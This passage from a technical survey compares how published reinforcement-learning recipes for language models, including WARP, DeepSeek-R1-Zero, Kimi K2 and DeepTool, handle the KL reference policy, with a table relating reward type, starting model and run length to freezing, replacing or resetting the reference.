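*WARP* (2024), by Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines several kinds of averaging. It trains a few policies separately, each with a moving average of its own weights as the reference. It then merges them and moves the merged model part of the way back towards the model that began the round. The next round starts from the result. Because the starting point changes each round, moving halfway back, for example, halves the drift per round but doesn't limit the total. As with Elastic Reset, the schedule doesn't respond to quality, so a bias that all the policies share survives the merging.

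A method can also keep both anchors throughout training. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) splits a fixed total penalty between the frozen reference and the latest policy, much like the two-distance methods described earlier. This method doesn't monitor any signal either, and if the weight on the frozen reference is too small, the penalty no longer usefully limits how far the policy moves overall.

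### What do the choices depend on?

| Recipe | Main reward | Starting model | Length | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Learned reward model | Fine-tuned | 3 rounds | Frozen |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Fixed rules | Base model | 10,400 steps | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Programs | Fine-tuned for reasoning | 8 runs | Reset when progress falters |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Programs and self-critique | Fine-tuned | Not given | Previous policy |
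| *DeepTool* | Step-by-step supervision | Fine-tuned | Up to 1,000 steps | None |

The clearest pattern is that developers' treatment of the reference varies with how well they can check the reward. They tend to freeze the reference when a learned model judges the answers, and to move or drop it when a program does. DeepSeek's brief use of preference rewards fits this pattern. Kimi K2 is a partial exception because it has no frozen reference even on subjective tasks, though its team takes other precautions there.

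Resets appear mainly in long runs, where the policy has had time to move far from a fixed reference. The experiments without a KL penalty by Mittal and colleagues and in *DeepTool* ended within 1,000 steps, so we can learn little from them about training without the penalty for 10,000 steps.

The starting model is the weakest predictor of what a recipe does with the reference. DeepSeek began with a base model and NVIDIA with one already trained to reason, yet both kept a very small penalty and reset the reference. Reasoning tasks usually have checkable answers, long responses and long training runs, so the recipes alone can't show which of these makes a moving reference worthwhile.

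Published recipes also come mostly from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety evaluations of their flagship models but generally not their reinforcement learning settings, so outsiders don't know what reference, if any, the strongest models are trained with.
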